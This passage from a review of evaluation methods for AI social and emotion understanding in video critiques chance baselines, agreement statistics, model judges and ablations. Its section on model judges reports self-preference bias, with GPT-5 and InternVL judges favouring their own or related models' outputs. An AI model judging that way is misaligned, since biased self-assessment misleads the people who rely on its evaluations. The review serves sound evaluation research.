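or 40 percent. Zhang and colleagues give this figure, but a few sentences earlier they also give 20 percent for the same task. The difference matters because the three Qwen models scored between 30 and 34 percent, which is above 20 and below 40. Even with only 100 questions, a guesser would score between 34 and 46 percent about 95 percent of the time, so the Qwen models did worse than guessing. On a separate task, picking the most telling frame from five, the largest Qwen model scored 35 percent. That looks similar to its 34 percent on cues, but chance there really is 20.

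Partial credit rewards a model for noticing some of the evidence, but the average score doesn't show how the model got its points. A model that always finds exactly one of the two cues scores 50 percent, and so does a model that finds both cues half the time and neither the other half. All-or-nothing marking lowers the guessing score to 10 percent but gives no credit for finding only one cue. A tester could also give half a point for each right cue and subtract a third of a point for each wrong one, which makes the average guessing score zero.

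### Near misses on a five-point scale

Exact match counts a rating as correct only if it equals the key. The key rates the employee in the invented clip −1 on the power scale, so a model that answers 0 gets no credit, and neither does a model that answers +2.

The table shows invented ratings of ten people by three hypothetical models. One makes only small errors, one always answers 0, and one detects unequal power but reverses who has more.

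| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Near-miss model | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| Constant model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversing model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Each model matches the key on five people, so exact match can't tell them apart. Average distance, the mean number of points between rating and key, does better:

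| Measure | Near-miss model | Constant model | Reversing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Average distance (lower is better) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Weighted kappa (higher is better) | 0.55 | 0 | −0.25 |

Average distance still makes the constant model look almost as good as the near-miss model, because an answer in the middle of the scale is never more than two points off. Weighted kappa corrects for this by dividing the average distance by the distance expected if the same ratings were assigned to the ten people at random, then subtracting the result from 1. For the near-miss model, the expected distance is 1.12, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.5/1.12, or 0.55. The constant model gets 0. The reversing model gets a negative score because it would do better if its ratings were shuffled. Ordinary Cohen's kappa, which ignores distance, would give the reversing model +0.25.

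Zhang and colleagues considered how far apart the ratings were when they measured agreement between raters, but they scored models by exact match. Anyone with the models' answers could calculate all three measures. Weighted kappa shouldn't be the only measure reported either, because it is as unstable as Krippendorff's alpha when a few answers dominate the key.

### Uneven emotion labels

Emotion labels are often distributed as unevenly as power ratings. Suppose that, of 100 clips, 80 are labeled neutral, 15 happy and 5 angry. A model that always answers "neutral" would be 80 percent accurate but would never identify an angry person.

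F1 is a score for one label at a time. It combines precision (the share of clips the model called angry that really are) and recall (the share of angry clips that it found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Class-weighted F1 averages the labels' F1 scores, weighting each score by the number of clips with that label. The always-neutral model gets 0.89 on neutral and 0 on the other two labels, for a weighted average of 0.71. A second model also has 80 percent accuracy, but it correctly labels 68 of the neutral clips, 9 of the happy ones and 3 of the angry ones. It mistakes 10 neutral clips for happy and 2 for angry, and it labels every happy or angry clip it misses as neutral. Its weighted F1 is 0.81.

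Weighted F1, however, gives rare labels little influence. If this model had also labeled as neutral the three angry clips it got right, its weighted F1 would be only about 0.04 lower. Macro F1, which counts every label equally, would be about 0.21 lower. Macro F1 is therefore the better choice for a tester interested in conflict, though with only five angry clips it will be very sensitive to chance.

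Both versions of F1 count only one label per clip as correct. If the key has "sad" and a model answers "disappointed", the model gets no credit, even though its answer is reasonable. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Customizing Visual Emotion Evaluation for MLLMs* that overlooking plausible answers is one reason studies of emotion recognition in images reach conflicting results.

Gao and colleagues let the model list emotions in its own words and score how close they are to the answer key's list. One measure uses published emotion wheels, which group related emotions, and counts how many groups the two lists share. The other uses ratings of each emotion word for pleasantness, energy and sense of control, so confusing surprise with joy lowers the score less than confusing anger with joy. On clips that evoke emotions in viewers, GPT-5.4 scored 68 percent on the wheel measure and 55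 percent on the ratings measure.

Neither percentage has a chance level, because random guessing isn't defined for free answers. A model that listed the same few common emotions for every clip would provide a useful baseline. GPT-5.4 scored highest of the 16 models on this task, but it may have had an advantage because it drafted the emotion lists for most of the clips before people checked them.

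### Linked questions

A model can answer that an employee says "That's fine" to hide disappointment, then answer "relieved" when asked how the employee feels. The model scores one out of two for accuracy, which doesn't reflect the contradiction. *R³-VQA* has a measure for such contradictions. Experts broke each clip into a chain of events and mental states that cause one another, and the benchmark has questions about each event, mental state and causal link.

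For the invented clip, one link in the chain would be that the employee wants Friday off and the manager refuses, so the employee is disappointed. It might produce five questions:

- What does the employee want?
- How does the manager respond?
- How does the employee feel afterwards?
- Why does the employee feel that way?
- What effect does the refusal have on the employee?

Sub-chain consistency is the share of such links on which the model gets every question right, and chain consistency is the same share for whole chains. GPT-4o, the best model, answered 83 percent of the questions correctly but got only 51 percent of the links and 29 percent of the chains completely right. People scored 91, 66 and 42 percent.

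*R³-VQA* interprets the low consistency scores as a sign that models struggle to follow cause and effect in social scenes. But much of the drop comes from requiring every answer in a chain to be correct. Chains average about 14 questions, and a model that answered 83 percent of questions correctly, with its mistakes scattered at random, would get a whole 14-question chain right only 7 percent of the time. GPT-4o's 29 percent is higher partly because chains vary in length and partly because its mistakes tend to cluster.

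The human scores are also less certain than they look. They match 437 right answers out of 481 and 18 complete chains out of 43, so people apparently answered only a tenth of the questions. With 43 chains, the margin of error puts the human chain score between about 27 and 57 percent, a range that includes GPT-4o's score.

Consistency scoring rewards a model for understanding a whole episode, and guessing earns almost nothing. But a model that contradicts itself gets zero, and so does one that misreads an employee as relieved and answers every question accordingly. To find contradictions, a tester would have to compare the model's answers with each other as well as with the answer key.

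### Scores from comparing clips in pairs

Deciding which of two clips should score higher is easier than rating each from 1 to 9, which requires raters to remember what a 6 looks like. Gao and colleagues used such comparisons to score most of their 2,524 clips on how pleasant, energetic and dominant the emotion is. Dominance, the sense of being in control, is the closest of these to power.

They began with direct ratings of 400 clips by 15 volunteers and kept 383 as anchors, whose scores stay fixed. For the other 2,141 clips, raters watched two at a time and answered that one was higher, that the other was higher, or that they were similar. A program then looked for the scores that best explain all 35,639 judgements. If clips A and B have scores μ_A and μ_B, the method assumes that

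*P*(A higher) = Λ(μ_A − μ_B − δ), where Λ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The margin δ allows for clips that look alike. If clip A scores one point higher than clip B and δ is 0.5, raters should choose A 62 percent of the time, B 18 percent and "similar" 20 percent. The program gives less weight to raters whose answers often conflict with the overall pattern. It mostly pairs clips whose scores are close and uncertain, because those comparisons are the most informative.

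To test the method, Gao and colleagues hid the scores of about 95 percent of the anchors and recovered them from comparisons. The recovered scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the direct ratings, where 1 means that both order the clips identically. They estimate that comparisons cost about 64 percent as much as direct ratings.

They ran this check on pleasantness, where raters agree best. The reliability of the 15 volunteers' average ratings was 0.89 for pleasantness, 0.73 for energy and 0.56 for dominance. By the standard conversion, the dominance figure implies a reliability of about 0.08 for a single rater. Comparing clips may make dominance easier to judge, but the check didn't test this.

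The method also gives each clip a provisional score based on emotion words that GPT-5.4 supplied, and pulls the final score towards it. This pull is meant to fade as comparisons accumulate, but with the published settings it still has 92 percent of its strength after nine comparisons, about as many as each score is based on. The answer key may therefore still partly reflect GPT-5.4's emotion words.

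Models rate the clips from 1 to 9 and are scored by the correlation between their ratings and the key. This rewards putting clips in the right order and ignores the size of the ratings, so rating every clip two points too high doesn't lower the score. On the anchors chosen for viewers' feelings, Qwen3-Omni, the strongest single model overall, reached 0.75 for pleasantness and 0.43 for dominance. The dominance ratings have a reliability of only 0.56, so even a model whose ratings matched the true average opinion would reach only about 0.75 on dominance, the square root of the reliability.

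Gao and colleagues also had five models compare clips and vote, which raised the dominance correlation to 0.62. The gain may come more from pooling the models than from comparing clips, since Qwen3-Omni alone did slightly worse on pleasantness when it compared clips (0.70) than when it rated them (0.75).

Each clip also gets a single dominance score, so the invented clip couldn't have one for the manager and another for the employee.

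## Scoring written descriptions

In *Social Caption*, Mathur and colleagues had people, and then model judges, score written descriptions. Ten vision-language models each wrote one holistic and one directed description for each of 50 one-minute clips.

### Twelve thousand marks

The researchers drew the 50 clips from the 145 in their Social-IQ 2.0 set. They kept the same mix of easy and hard clips, numbers of people on screen, amounts of dialogue and kinds of question. They hired raters in the United States through Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. Two raters marked every description from 1 to 5 on six items:

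| Holistic description | Directed description |
|---|---|
| Scene: setting, time of day, mood | Scene details that matter to the question |
| Individuals: appearance, expressions, actions | Key individuals |
| Topic and context, including relationships | Relevant interactions |
| Socio-emotional analysis: emotions, power, conflict or harmony | Relevant context |
| Answer detail | Answer detail |
| Adherence to the prompt | Adherence to the prompt |

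With ten models, 50 clips, six items and two raters, there are 6,000 marks for each kind of description, or 12,000 in all. The raters spent 100 hours on 2,000 readings, or about three minutes each. That is little time to watch a clip, read a description with four headings and choose six marks, though a rater who marked several descriptions of one clip may have watched it only once.

The table shows the average human marks. The lowest possible total is 6, because every item starts at 1.

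| Model | Holistic total (of 30) | Socio-emotional item (of 5) | Directed total (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.14 | 4.38 | 25.94 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24.46 | 4.14 | 23.42 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.24 | 3.87 | 23.49 |
| InternVL2-8B | 23.13 | 3.72 | 19.88 |
| GPT-4o | 22.85 | 3.99 | 24.42 |
| MiniCPM-V2.6 | 22.35 | 3.93 | 23.51 |
| InternVL3-8B | 21.78 | 3.70 | 23.01 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 21.72 | 3.59 | 20.14 |
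| Qwen2-VL-7B | 21.63 | 3.50 | 18.90 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 14.84 | 2.37 | 8.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did significantly better than every other model on holistic descriptions, but its lead over GPT-4o on directed descriptions could be due to chance. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, did not differ significantly from GPT-4o on either type. This is weak evidence that the two perform equally well, because a test with 50 clips has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations and would often miss smaller ones.

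Mathur and colleagues conclude that doing well on multiple-choice questions doesn't guarantee good descriptions, citing Qwen2.5-Omni as their example. It answered 68 percent of all 943 questions correctly, about as many as several other small models, yet its descriptions came last by a wide margin. But on the questions about the 50 clips the models described, it scored only 54 percent, the worst of the ten, so it was last at both tasks on the same clips. The other nine models' scores on those questions were less than 2 points from their overall scores. Some of Qwen2.5-Omni's descriptions were also repetitive or malformed, which may have more to do with producing text than with understanding people.

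Results from other models support the conclusion better. On the same 50 clips, InternVL2 had the second-lowest multiple-choice score (68 percent) but the fourth-highest holistic total for its descriptions. Qwen2-VL scored higher on multiple choice (73 percent) but ranked ninth for its descriptions. The two models' description totals differ by only 1.5 points out of 30, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

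### Several qualities in one mark

Of the six items, only the socio-emotional one directly covers emotions, power, and conflict or harmony, and it combines them in a single score. Suppose one model's description of the invented clip correctly calls the employee disappointed but presents the two people as equals, while another's includes the manager's authority but calls the employee relieved. Both might get a 3, and the average wouldn't show which model was wrong about emotion and which was wrong about power. GPT-4o's 3.99 therefore doesn't show whether it is better at describing emotion or power.

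The rating guide causes a similar problem. A mark of 1 means that an answer "lacks detail or is incorrect", so a model that never mentions power can get the same mark as one that reverses who has it. These are very different failures for someone deciding whether to put a model in an assistive robot.

The six items also may not measure six different things. Averaged over the ten models, the human marks for the holistic items range only from 3.6 for individuals to 3.8 for the scene, and the socio-emotional average is 3.7. Raters may have formed one impression of each description and carried it across the items, which psychologists call the halo effect. Models that describe clothing well may also describe feelings well. The averages can't distinguish between these explanations, but they give little reason to treat the socio-emotional item as a specialised test.

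Small gaps on that item mean little because each figure averages 100 marks. If individual marks vary by about one point, the margin of error is roughly 0.2, so Qwen2.5-VL's 3.87 and InternVL2's 3.72 are effectively the same.

Two of the six items, worth 10 of the 30 points, reward detail and following the prompt. A fluent model could earn these points without understanding the people in the clip. Removing these items from the human ratings would move LLaVA-NeXT-Video just ahead of InternVL3-8B and leave the other models' ranks unchanged. The items are a bigger problem when a model does the scoring.

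Splitting the socio-emotional item into three would fix the most serious weakness. Raters would mark emotion, power, and conflict or harmony separately, and could choose "not present in this clip" for all but emotion. This would add 2,000 marks to the 12,000 for the 50 clips.

### Models as judges

Mathur and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, InternVL3-8B and the much larger InternVL3-78B as judges, with the same instructions as the human raters. Only the first two were also among the ten models tested. Each judge received the clip, its transcript and a model's description, and returned six marks with brief reasons. The table shows the totals for holistic descriptions.

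| Model that wrote the description | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | InternVL3-8B | InternVL3-78B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.14 | 29.96 | 30.00 | 29.96 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24.46 | 26.98 | 29.78 | 28.38 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.24 | 23.62 | 29.26 | 27.48 |
| InternVL2-8B | 23.13 | 21.78 | 27.76 | 25.72 |
| GPT-4o | 22.85 | 27.54 | 29.16 | 28.34 |
| MiniCPM-V2.6 | 22.35 | 22.94 | 29.18 | 27.54 |
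| InternVL3-8B | 21.78 | 23.38 | 29.56 | 28.68 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 21.72 | 20.62 | 27.72 | 26.22 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 21.63 | 20.16 | 26.12 | 24.84 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 14.84 | 13.06 | 21.74 | 19.32 |

InternVL3-8B gave six of the ten models at least 29 points, and it gave Gemini 2.5 Pro full marks on every item for all 50 clips. Human raters' scores for the same six models spanned more than 4 points, but InternVL3-8B's spanned less than 1. Scores this close to the maximum leave almost no room for a better model to score higher, so InternVL3-8B would be nearly useless as a judge for comparing newer systems.

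Gemini 2.5 Pro gave lower scores overall, and the evidence that it favoured its own descriptions is mixed. It gave them a total of 29.96, but InternVL3-78B, which was not under test, gave them exactly the same total. Gemini scored GPT-4o's descriptions 4.7 points above the human figure and its own 3.8 points above. However, its own total could have risen by only 3.9 points, so this comparison can't settle the question.

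InternVL3-8B raised its own total by 7.8 points, compared with an average of 5.6 for the other nine models. The 78B version also gave its largest increase, 6.9 points, to InternVL3-8B. This could be a preference for the family's own style. But Gemini also raised InternVL3-8B's total more than that of any other open model, so the human raters may have undervalued its descriptions.

This kind of favouritism has been found where the right answers are known. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had models mark computer code against tests that a program could run. They compared how often each judge passed failing code of its own with how often it passed failing code from unrelated models. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to make this mistake on its own code. It was also the most accurate of the 12 judges, matching the test results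 97 percent of the time, so the ratio compares small numbers of errors. On medical conversations, where the criteria are more subjective, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of judges did. Letting five models from different families vote reduced the bias on a test of instruction-following but didn't remove it.

### Descriptions of the wrong video

A judge might also give high marks to anything that looks well organised. To check this, Mathur and colleagues paired each description with three unrelated videos and had the judges mark it again. The table gives the averages over the ten models.

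| Judge | Holistic: right video | Holistic: wrong video | Directed: right video | Directed: wrong video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.0 | 9.4 | 20.8 | 6.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 28.0 | 11.8 | 25.2 | 9.2 |
| InternVL3-78B | 26.6 | 7.9 | 24.2 | 7.0 |

All three judges gave clearly lower scores to descriptions of the wrong video. InternVL3-8B was again the most lenient. It gave Qwen2.5-VL's mismatched holistic descriptions an average of 14.3 points, about what people gave Qwen2.5-Omni's descriptions of the right video.

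Nearly half of the 9.4 points Gemini gave were for adherence to the prompt. It scored nine of the ten models between 4.1 and 4.8 out of 5 on that item, even though the description was of a different clip. The InternVL judges gave 2.2 or less. The judges evidently interpreted the item differently. Either interpretation is defensible, since a description can follow the instructions perfectly and still be about the wrong people.

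The test rules out a judge that ignores the video, but it is easy because an unrelated clip usually has different people, clothes and rooms. A judge could pass it without being able to tell disappointment from relief.

The judges can disagree widely on such questions, as the example of the nodding man shows. MiniCPM-V2.6 answered that he nods to show agreement, which matches the answer key. Both InternVL judges gave the answer favourable comments, which broadly fit the human marks. Gemini labelled it "completely incorrect" and described the man as acting in a motion-capture suit, but it also chose agreement when it answered the same question in multiple-choice form.

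### What an agreement of 86.6 percent means

Mathur and colleagues report that human raters agreed strongly on holistic descriptions, with an F1 of 86.6 percent. To calculate it, they counted any mark of 3 or more as "high quality" and anything lower as "low quality". For two raters, the F1 formula simplifies to

F1 = 2*a* / (2*a* + *b*)

where *a* is the share of items that both raters pass and *b* is the share that only one of them passes. Items that both raters fail don't enter the formula.

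If two raters each pass 80 of 100 items at random, without watching any video, they will both pass 64 of them on average. Their F1 is twice that number divided by their 160 total passes, or 80 percent. In general, two raters who each pass a share *p* of items independently get an F1 of *p*, so two people who each passed 86.6 percent of the items independently would get an F1 of 86.6 percent.

The pass rate isn't published, but the average human mark was 3.7, so raters probably passed most items. The F1 therefore can't show whether raters agreed because they saw the same strengths and weaknesses or because both usually gave a 3 or more.

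A judge that passes everything does even better. If a human rater passes 80 of 100 items, this judge agrees on those 80 and also passes the 20 the rater fails, for an F1 of 160/180, or 89 percent. When the rater passes a share *p* of items, the judge's F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*), which is higher than *p* whenever *p* is between 0 and 1. If people pass 85 percent of items, this judge gets 92 percent. Mathur and colleagues take the InternVL judges' scores of 91.4 and 91.7 percent as evidence that model judges can match human judgement, but a judge that passed every description would score about the same.

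The published figures also conflict with each other. An F1 of 86.6 percent limits how often two raters can disagree. Disagreement is greatest when no item fails with both raters, and even then their raw agreement must be at least

0.866 / (2 − 0.866) = 0.764

or 76 percent. Averaging separate F1 scores for each clip or model wouldn't lower this limit. Yet the reported raw agreement is 62 percent. All eight comparisons between raters or judges have the same conflict, so the two measures can't rest on the same cut-off as described.

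One possible explanation is that the raw agreement used a cut-off of 4, so two marks agreed if both were at least 4 or both were lower. InternVL3-8B gave almost everything a 4 or 5, so its agreement with people would then be close to the share of human marks that were 4 or 5. Its reported agreement is 58 percent, a plausible share for marks that average 3.7. In that case, two raters who independently gave 58 percent of descriptions a 4 or 5 would agree about 51 percent of the time, and 62 percent agreement would correspond to a kappa of only about 0.2.

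The average gap between two raters' original marks does not depend on the cut-off. It was 1.07 points for holistic descriptions and 1.10 for directed ones, which is large on a scale from 1 to 5. For comparison, suppose 5 percent of marks were 1, 10 percent were 2, 23 percent were 3, 34 percent were 4 and 28 percent were 5. These invented shares also average 3.7. Two raters drawing marks at random from them would differ by 1.22 points on average, not much more than the real raters did. A judge that always answered 4 would differ from one of these random raters by only 0.86 points on average.

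It is therefore unsurprising that InternVL3-78B came closer to human raters (0.93) than they came to each other. It might be tracking the average opinion with less noise than any one person, or it might be giving most descriptions a 4 or 5. A better test is whether the judge ranks the models in the same order as people do. The last row of this table gives the rank correlation between each judge's holistic totals and the human ones, calculated from the published averages.

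| Measure (holistic) | Two people | Gemini 2.5 Pro and people | InternVL3-8B and people | InternVL3-78B and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 86.6% | 86.5% | 91.4% | 91.7% |
| Raw agreement | 62.0% | 63.5% | 58.5% | 60.7% |
| Average gap | 1.07 | 1.05 | 1.06 | 0.93 |
| Rank correlation across the ten models | – | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

InternVL3-78B has the highest F1 and the smallest gap, but its ranking of the ten models is the least similar to the human ranking. Gemini has the lowest F1 of the judges, but its ranking is the most similar. These correlations are rough because they cover only ten models, though InternVL3-78B also has the lowest correlation for directed descriptions (0.85, against 0.92 for the other two judges).

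Mathur and colleagues advise treating judge scores mainly as relative, not absolute. Relative scores are reliable for large differences, since every judge ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first and Qwen2.5-Omni last, but not for small ones. On holistic descriptions, people scored InternVL2 0.3 points above GPT-4o, while the Gemini judge scored GPT-4o 5.8 points above InternVL2.

### Grading the steps of an answer

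A total out of 30 doesn't show which evidence led a model to its conclusion. In *Social Genome*, Mathur and colleagues try to measure this by comparing a model's reasoning with a person's. The model answers a multiple-choice question and lists its evidence. It labels each step as visual, verbal or vocal (how something sounds), and notes whether the step needs outside knowledge. For the invented clip, a person might write:

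- The employee asks for Friday off and the manager refuses (verbal).
- The employee looks down before answering (visual).
- People often look away when they are let down (outside knowledge).

Paid annotators wrote one such list for each question, and trained experts checked them. The lists average about four steps. Visual evidence appears in 44 percent of the steps and outside knowledge in 51 percent, which suggests that people rely heavily on information that isn't in the footage.

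To compare a model's list of steps with a human's, a program converts each step into a set of numbers that represents its meaning. For each of the model's steps, it finds the human step closest in meaning, then averages the similarities. Other measures count the types of evidence found in both lists, compare the order in which those types appear, and check whether both lists include the same emotions.

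The best model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, answered 74 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 85 percent for people. No model matched even 22 percent of the emotions in the human lists. Part of this mismatch may come from differences in wording, or from valid reasons that the annotator did not write down. Each question has only one human list, so a model that reaches the right answer for other good reasons loses credit.

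The similarity measure averages over the model's steps only, so a model that writes one safe, obvious step can score well without mentioning anything else. Video-ChatGPT had the highest step similarity in most conditions, although its accuracy was far below that of the leading models. When trained annotators rated 48 lists without knowing which model wrote them, they put Video-ChatGPT in the bottom group and Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o at the top. The annotators agreed closely, with kappas between 0.87 and 0.94.

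A step can have the correct evidence label even when the model invented the evidence. The annotators found that 98 percent of the labels were correct, but LongVA, an open model that receives no sound, cited a woman's "tone suggesting frustration" after identifying her dissatisfied face.

Showing models solved examples made some of their lists more like human ones, with similar types of evidence in a similar order, but accuracy fell for every model except GPT-4o.

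### Testing the judge

*LF-VideoQA* (2026), a benchmark of long written answers about what film characters think and feel, uses a judge to decide whether an answer asserts, contradicts or omits each claim in a rubric. For the invented clip, the claims could include that the employee is disappointed and that the manager has the authority to refuse. This removes both main weaknesses of the socio-emotional item, because power is judged separately and omissions are distinguished from errors.

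Three judges, two versions of GPT-5.6 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave similar verdicts on 27,875 claims. Kappa was between 0.71 and 0.78 for each pair, and highest for the two GPT models, so the choice of judge mattered fairly little. But because all three judges are models, they may agree on some verdicts that are wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research showing that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

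*CineMME* (2026), a benchmark of film understanding, reports a correlation of 0.758 between its judge and the average of two experts on 110 answers. The two experts correlated at 0.752 with each other. *CineMME* warns that these two figures use different reference scores. An average of two experts is less noisy than one expert's scores, and so easier to match. Against a single expert, the judge's correlation would be about 0.71, still close to the 0.752 between the experts.

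*ReactionBench* (Zhao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) asks models to explain why a viewer reacted to something in a video. A judge that sees only text compares each explanation with ones that people wrote. To check the judge, three people rated 84 of the explanations on the same rubric. The judge's correlation with individual raters averaged 0.447, and the raters' correlation with each other averaged 0.441. The judge was therefore about as good as one more rater, which isn't very good, because the raters often disagreed. The judge scored higher against the average of all three raters, at 0.593, but the comparison with individual raters is fairer.

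A judge also needs testing on the exact task it will mark. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a study of how people rate AI tools, one judge's marks correlated with the human average at 0.58 for image generation but only 0.16 for inventing acronyms. Doing well at judging descriptions of films is therefore weak evidence that a judge can recognise a forced smile.

One risk in scoring social descriptions for detail is that a model judge may mistake wordiness for useful detail and reward padding. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that when models rated how wordy other models' answers were, their ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with answer length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided the crudest version of this mistake, giving long descriptions of the wrong video a 1 for detail.

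The second risk is that a judge will be too certain about what people feel. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) argues that language models can choose the same emotion as most people without reflecting how much people disagree. If four of ten viewers think the employee is indifferent, a judge may still mark "indifferent" as plainly wrong.

Models probably judge answers better when they can see the video. *VideoJudge* (Waheed, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that language models working from a written description of a video judged answers less well than models that saw the video. The text-only judges had at most 14 billion parameters and the video judges had up to 72 billion, so size may explain part of the difference.

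Changing details in an answer is a harder test than swapping the whole video. *PlaylistEval* (Islam and Song, 2026) starts with a correct answer and uses a model to add visual errors, such as a wrong gesture or colour, that can't be detected from the transcript. The judge then chooses the better of two versions. The best of 17 models chose correctly 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On a sample of the pairs, people chose the intended answer 93 percent of the time. Some weaker judges reversed their choice on about half the pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. The footage ran to about 100 hours per subject, so much of the difficulty was finding the right moment, and judges should do better on a one-minute clip.

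The same method would work for social errors. A tester could take a good description of the invented clip and change "disappointed" to "relieved" in one copy, state in another that the employee makes the final decision about Friday, and call the exchange an open quarrel in a third. If the judge gives all the copies the same socio-emotional mark as the original, its other marks on that item are unreliable.

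## Checking whether the model uses the video

A correct answer doesn't show what evidence the model used. Most people could guess, without watching the Social-IQ 2.0 clip, why the man in it is nodding, and so could a model. To find out whether a model needs the clip, testers run an ablation, in which they ask the same questions with part of the input removed and compare the scores. They may keep only the answer options, or remove only the pictures, the transcript, the sound or the words that name a relationship.

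### The answer options alone

A model that gets only the four answer options, without the video or the question, should score about 25 percent. *DeSIQ* trained T5-small, a small language model, on the options from Social-IQ, and it chose the right answer every time when tested on options it hadn't seen. On Social-IQ 2.0, it scored 63 percent on the 943 questions that *Social Caption* later used.

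To find out what the model had learned, they swapped options between questions. The table shows T5-small's accuracy when given only the four options.

| Options in the test | Social-IQ | Social-IQ 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0 | 63.4 |
| Wrong answers replaced by other questions' wrong answers | 100.0 | 59.7 |
| Right answer replaced by another question's right answer | 100.0 | 62.4 |
| Wrong answers replaced by other questions' right answers | 25.0 | 24.7 |
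| Right answer replaced by another question's wrong answer | 23.8 | 23.7 |

The third row is the most informative because the "right" answer there belonged to a different question, yet the model picked it just as often. It had learned how annotators write right answers, regardless of the question. The invented question about the employee has a similar flaw. "Disappointed, but unwilling to show it" is much longer and more careful than "Relieved", "Amused" or "Indifferent", so a model could pick it for its style.

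The 63 percent doesn't apply to every model, because T5-small could learn these habits from thousands of training questions. Most published scores come from models that weren't specifically trained for the test, and GPT-3, given only the options, tended to pick the first one. But the training questions and answers are public, so a newer model may have learned the same habits from them.

The researchers repaired the dataset by replacing every wrong option with a correct answer to a question about another video. On the repaired Social-IQ 2.0, T5-small scored 28 percent from the options alone. But the repair made it easier to rule out wrong options by comparing them with the question. For example, an answer about a lost board game is obviously wrong for a question about a wedding speech. Without the clip, a version of the model that read the question and options together scored 57 percent. Adding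 the video raised this to 69 percent, and adding the sound instead raised it to 74 percent.

The score fell to 38 percent when the model received the transcript, video and sound together. This input included everything the higher-scoring runs used, so the model must have handled the combination badly. Each result also comes from a single training run. Scores can therefore change a lot for reasons unrelated to how much evidence the input contains.

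Larger models can take the same shortcuts. In *VEGAS*, Li, Fei and colleagues (2025) trained Video-LLaVA, a vision-language model, on Social-IQ 2.0. It scored 70 percent when given only the answer options and 78 percent when also given the question. Adding the video lowered the score by 0.4 points.

They then built their own model, also called VEGAS, which selects the frames relevant to the question. It scored 66 percent without the video and 76 percent with it, and they take the gain of 9.3 points as evidence that it uses the pictures. With the video, however, VEGAS scored almost 2 points below Video-LLaVA. Its gain was larger than Video-LLaVA's because its score without the video was 11.5 points lower. Comparing models by their gain from video therefore requires both scores, since a model's gain can also increase when it does worse without the video.

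### Words without pictures, and pictures without words

Mathur and colleagues tested models on their 943 questions with and without the transcript. Both times, the models received the question, the options and the sampled frames.

| Model | Without transcript | With transcript | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongVA | 52.98 | 65.43 | 12.45 |
| Oryx-1.5 | 56.60 | 67.02 | 10.42 |
| InternVL2-8B | 60.64 | 67.77 | 7.13 |
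| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 63.72 | 68.42 | 4.70 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 63.51 | 68.94 | 5.43 |
| MiniCPM-V2.6 | 63.79 | 69.86 | 6.07 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.26 | 70.00 | 5.74 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 65.32 | 72.02 | 6.70 |
| InternVL3-8B | 67.23 | 73.83 | 6.60 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.62 | 78.40 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 71.74 | 78.58 | 6.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.20 | 82.08 | 2.88 |

They also tested Qwen2-7B, a text-only language model, on the question, options and transcript, and it scored 64.64 percent. LongVA, which adds a vision encoder to the same language model, got only about seven more questions right, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.25 after correction). Without the transcript, LongVA scored nearly 12 points lower than Qwen2-7B did with it. LongVA therefore seems to rely mostly on the text.

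The transcript seems to matter little for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 79 percent without it and 82 percent with it, close to the human score of about 85 percent. Mathur and colleagues conclude that the two Gemini models use nonverbal cues better than the other models do.

The two findings suggest different conclusions partly because they come from different comparisons. LongVA's result shows how much pictures add to words, while Gemini's shows the reverse. Nobody tested Gemini on the transcript without the pictures. If it scored 80 percent that way, the pictures would add only 2 points, and its results would be much more like LongVA's.

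Gemini also had less room to improve. With the human score as a rough ceiling, the transcript closed about half of the remaining gap for Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 39 percent for LongVA, and only a tenth for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

A model can also score high without the transcript for reasons other than good vision. Gemini may have guessed well from the question and options, read the on-screen text in some Social-IQ 2.0 clips, or seen the public answers in training. To separate these explanations, a tester needs four runs for every model: with neither the transcript nor the pictures, with only the transcript, with only the pictures, and with both. Mathur and colleagues ran two of the four for each vision-language model. The run with neither is especially useful because it shows how well a model can guess.

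The comparison between LongVA and its language model isn't a true ablation because LongVA had extra training, which may have changed how well it handles text. A true ablation would test LongVA itself on the transcript without the pictures, but that result is missing. If LongVA scored 60 percent on that test, the pictures would be adding 5 points.

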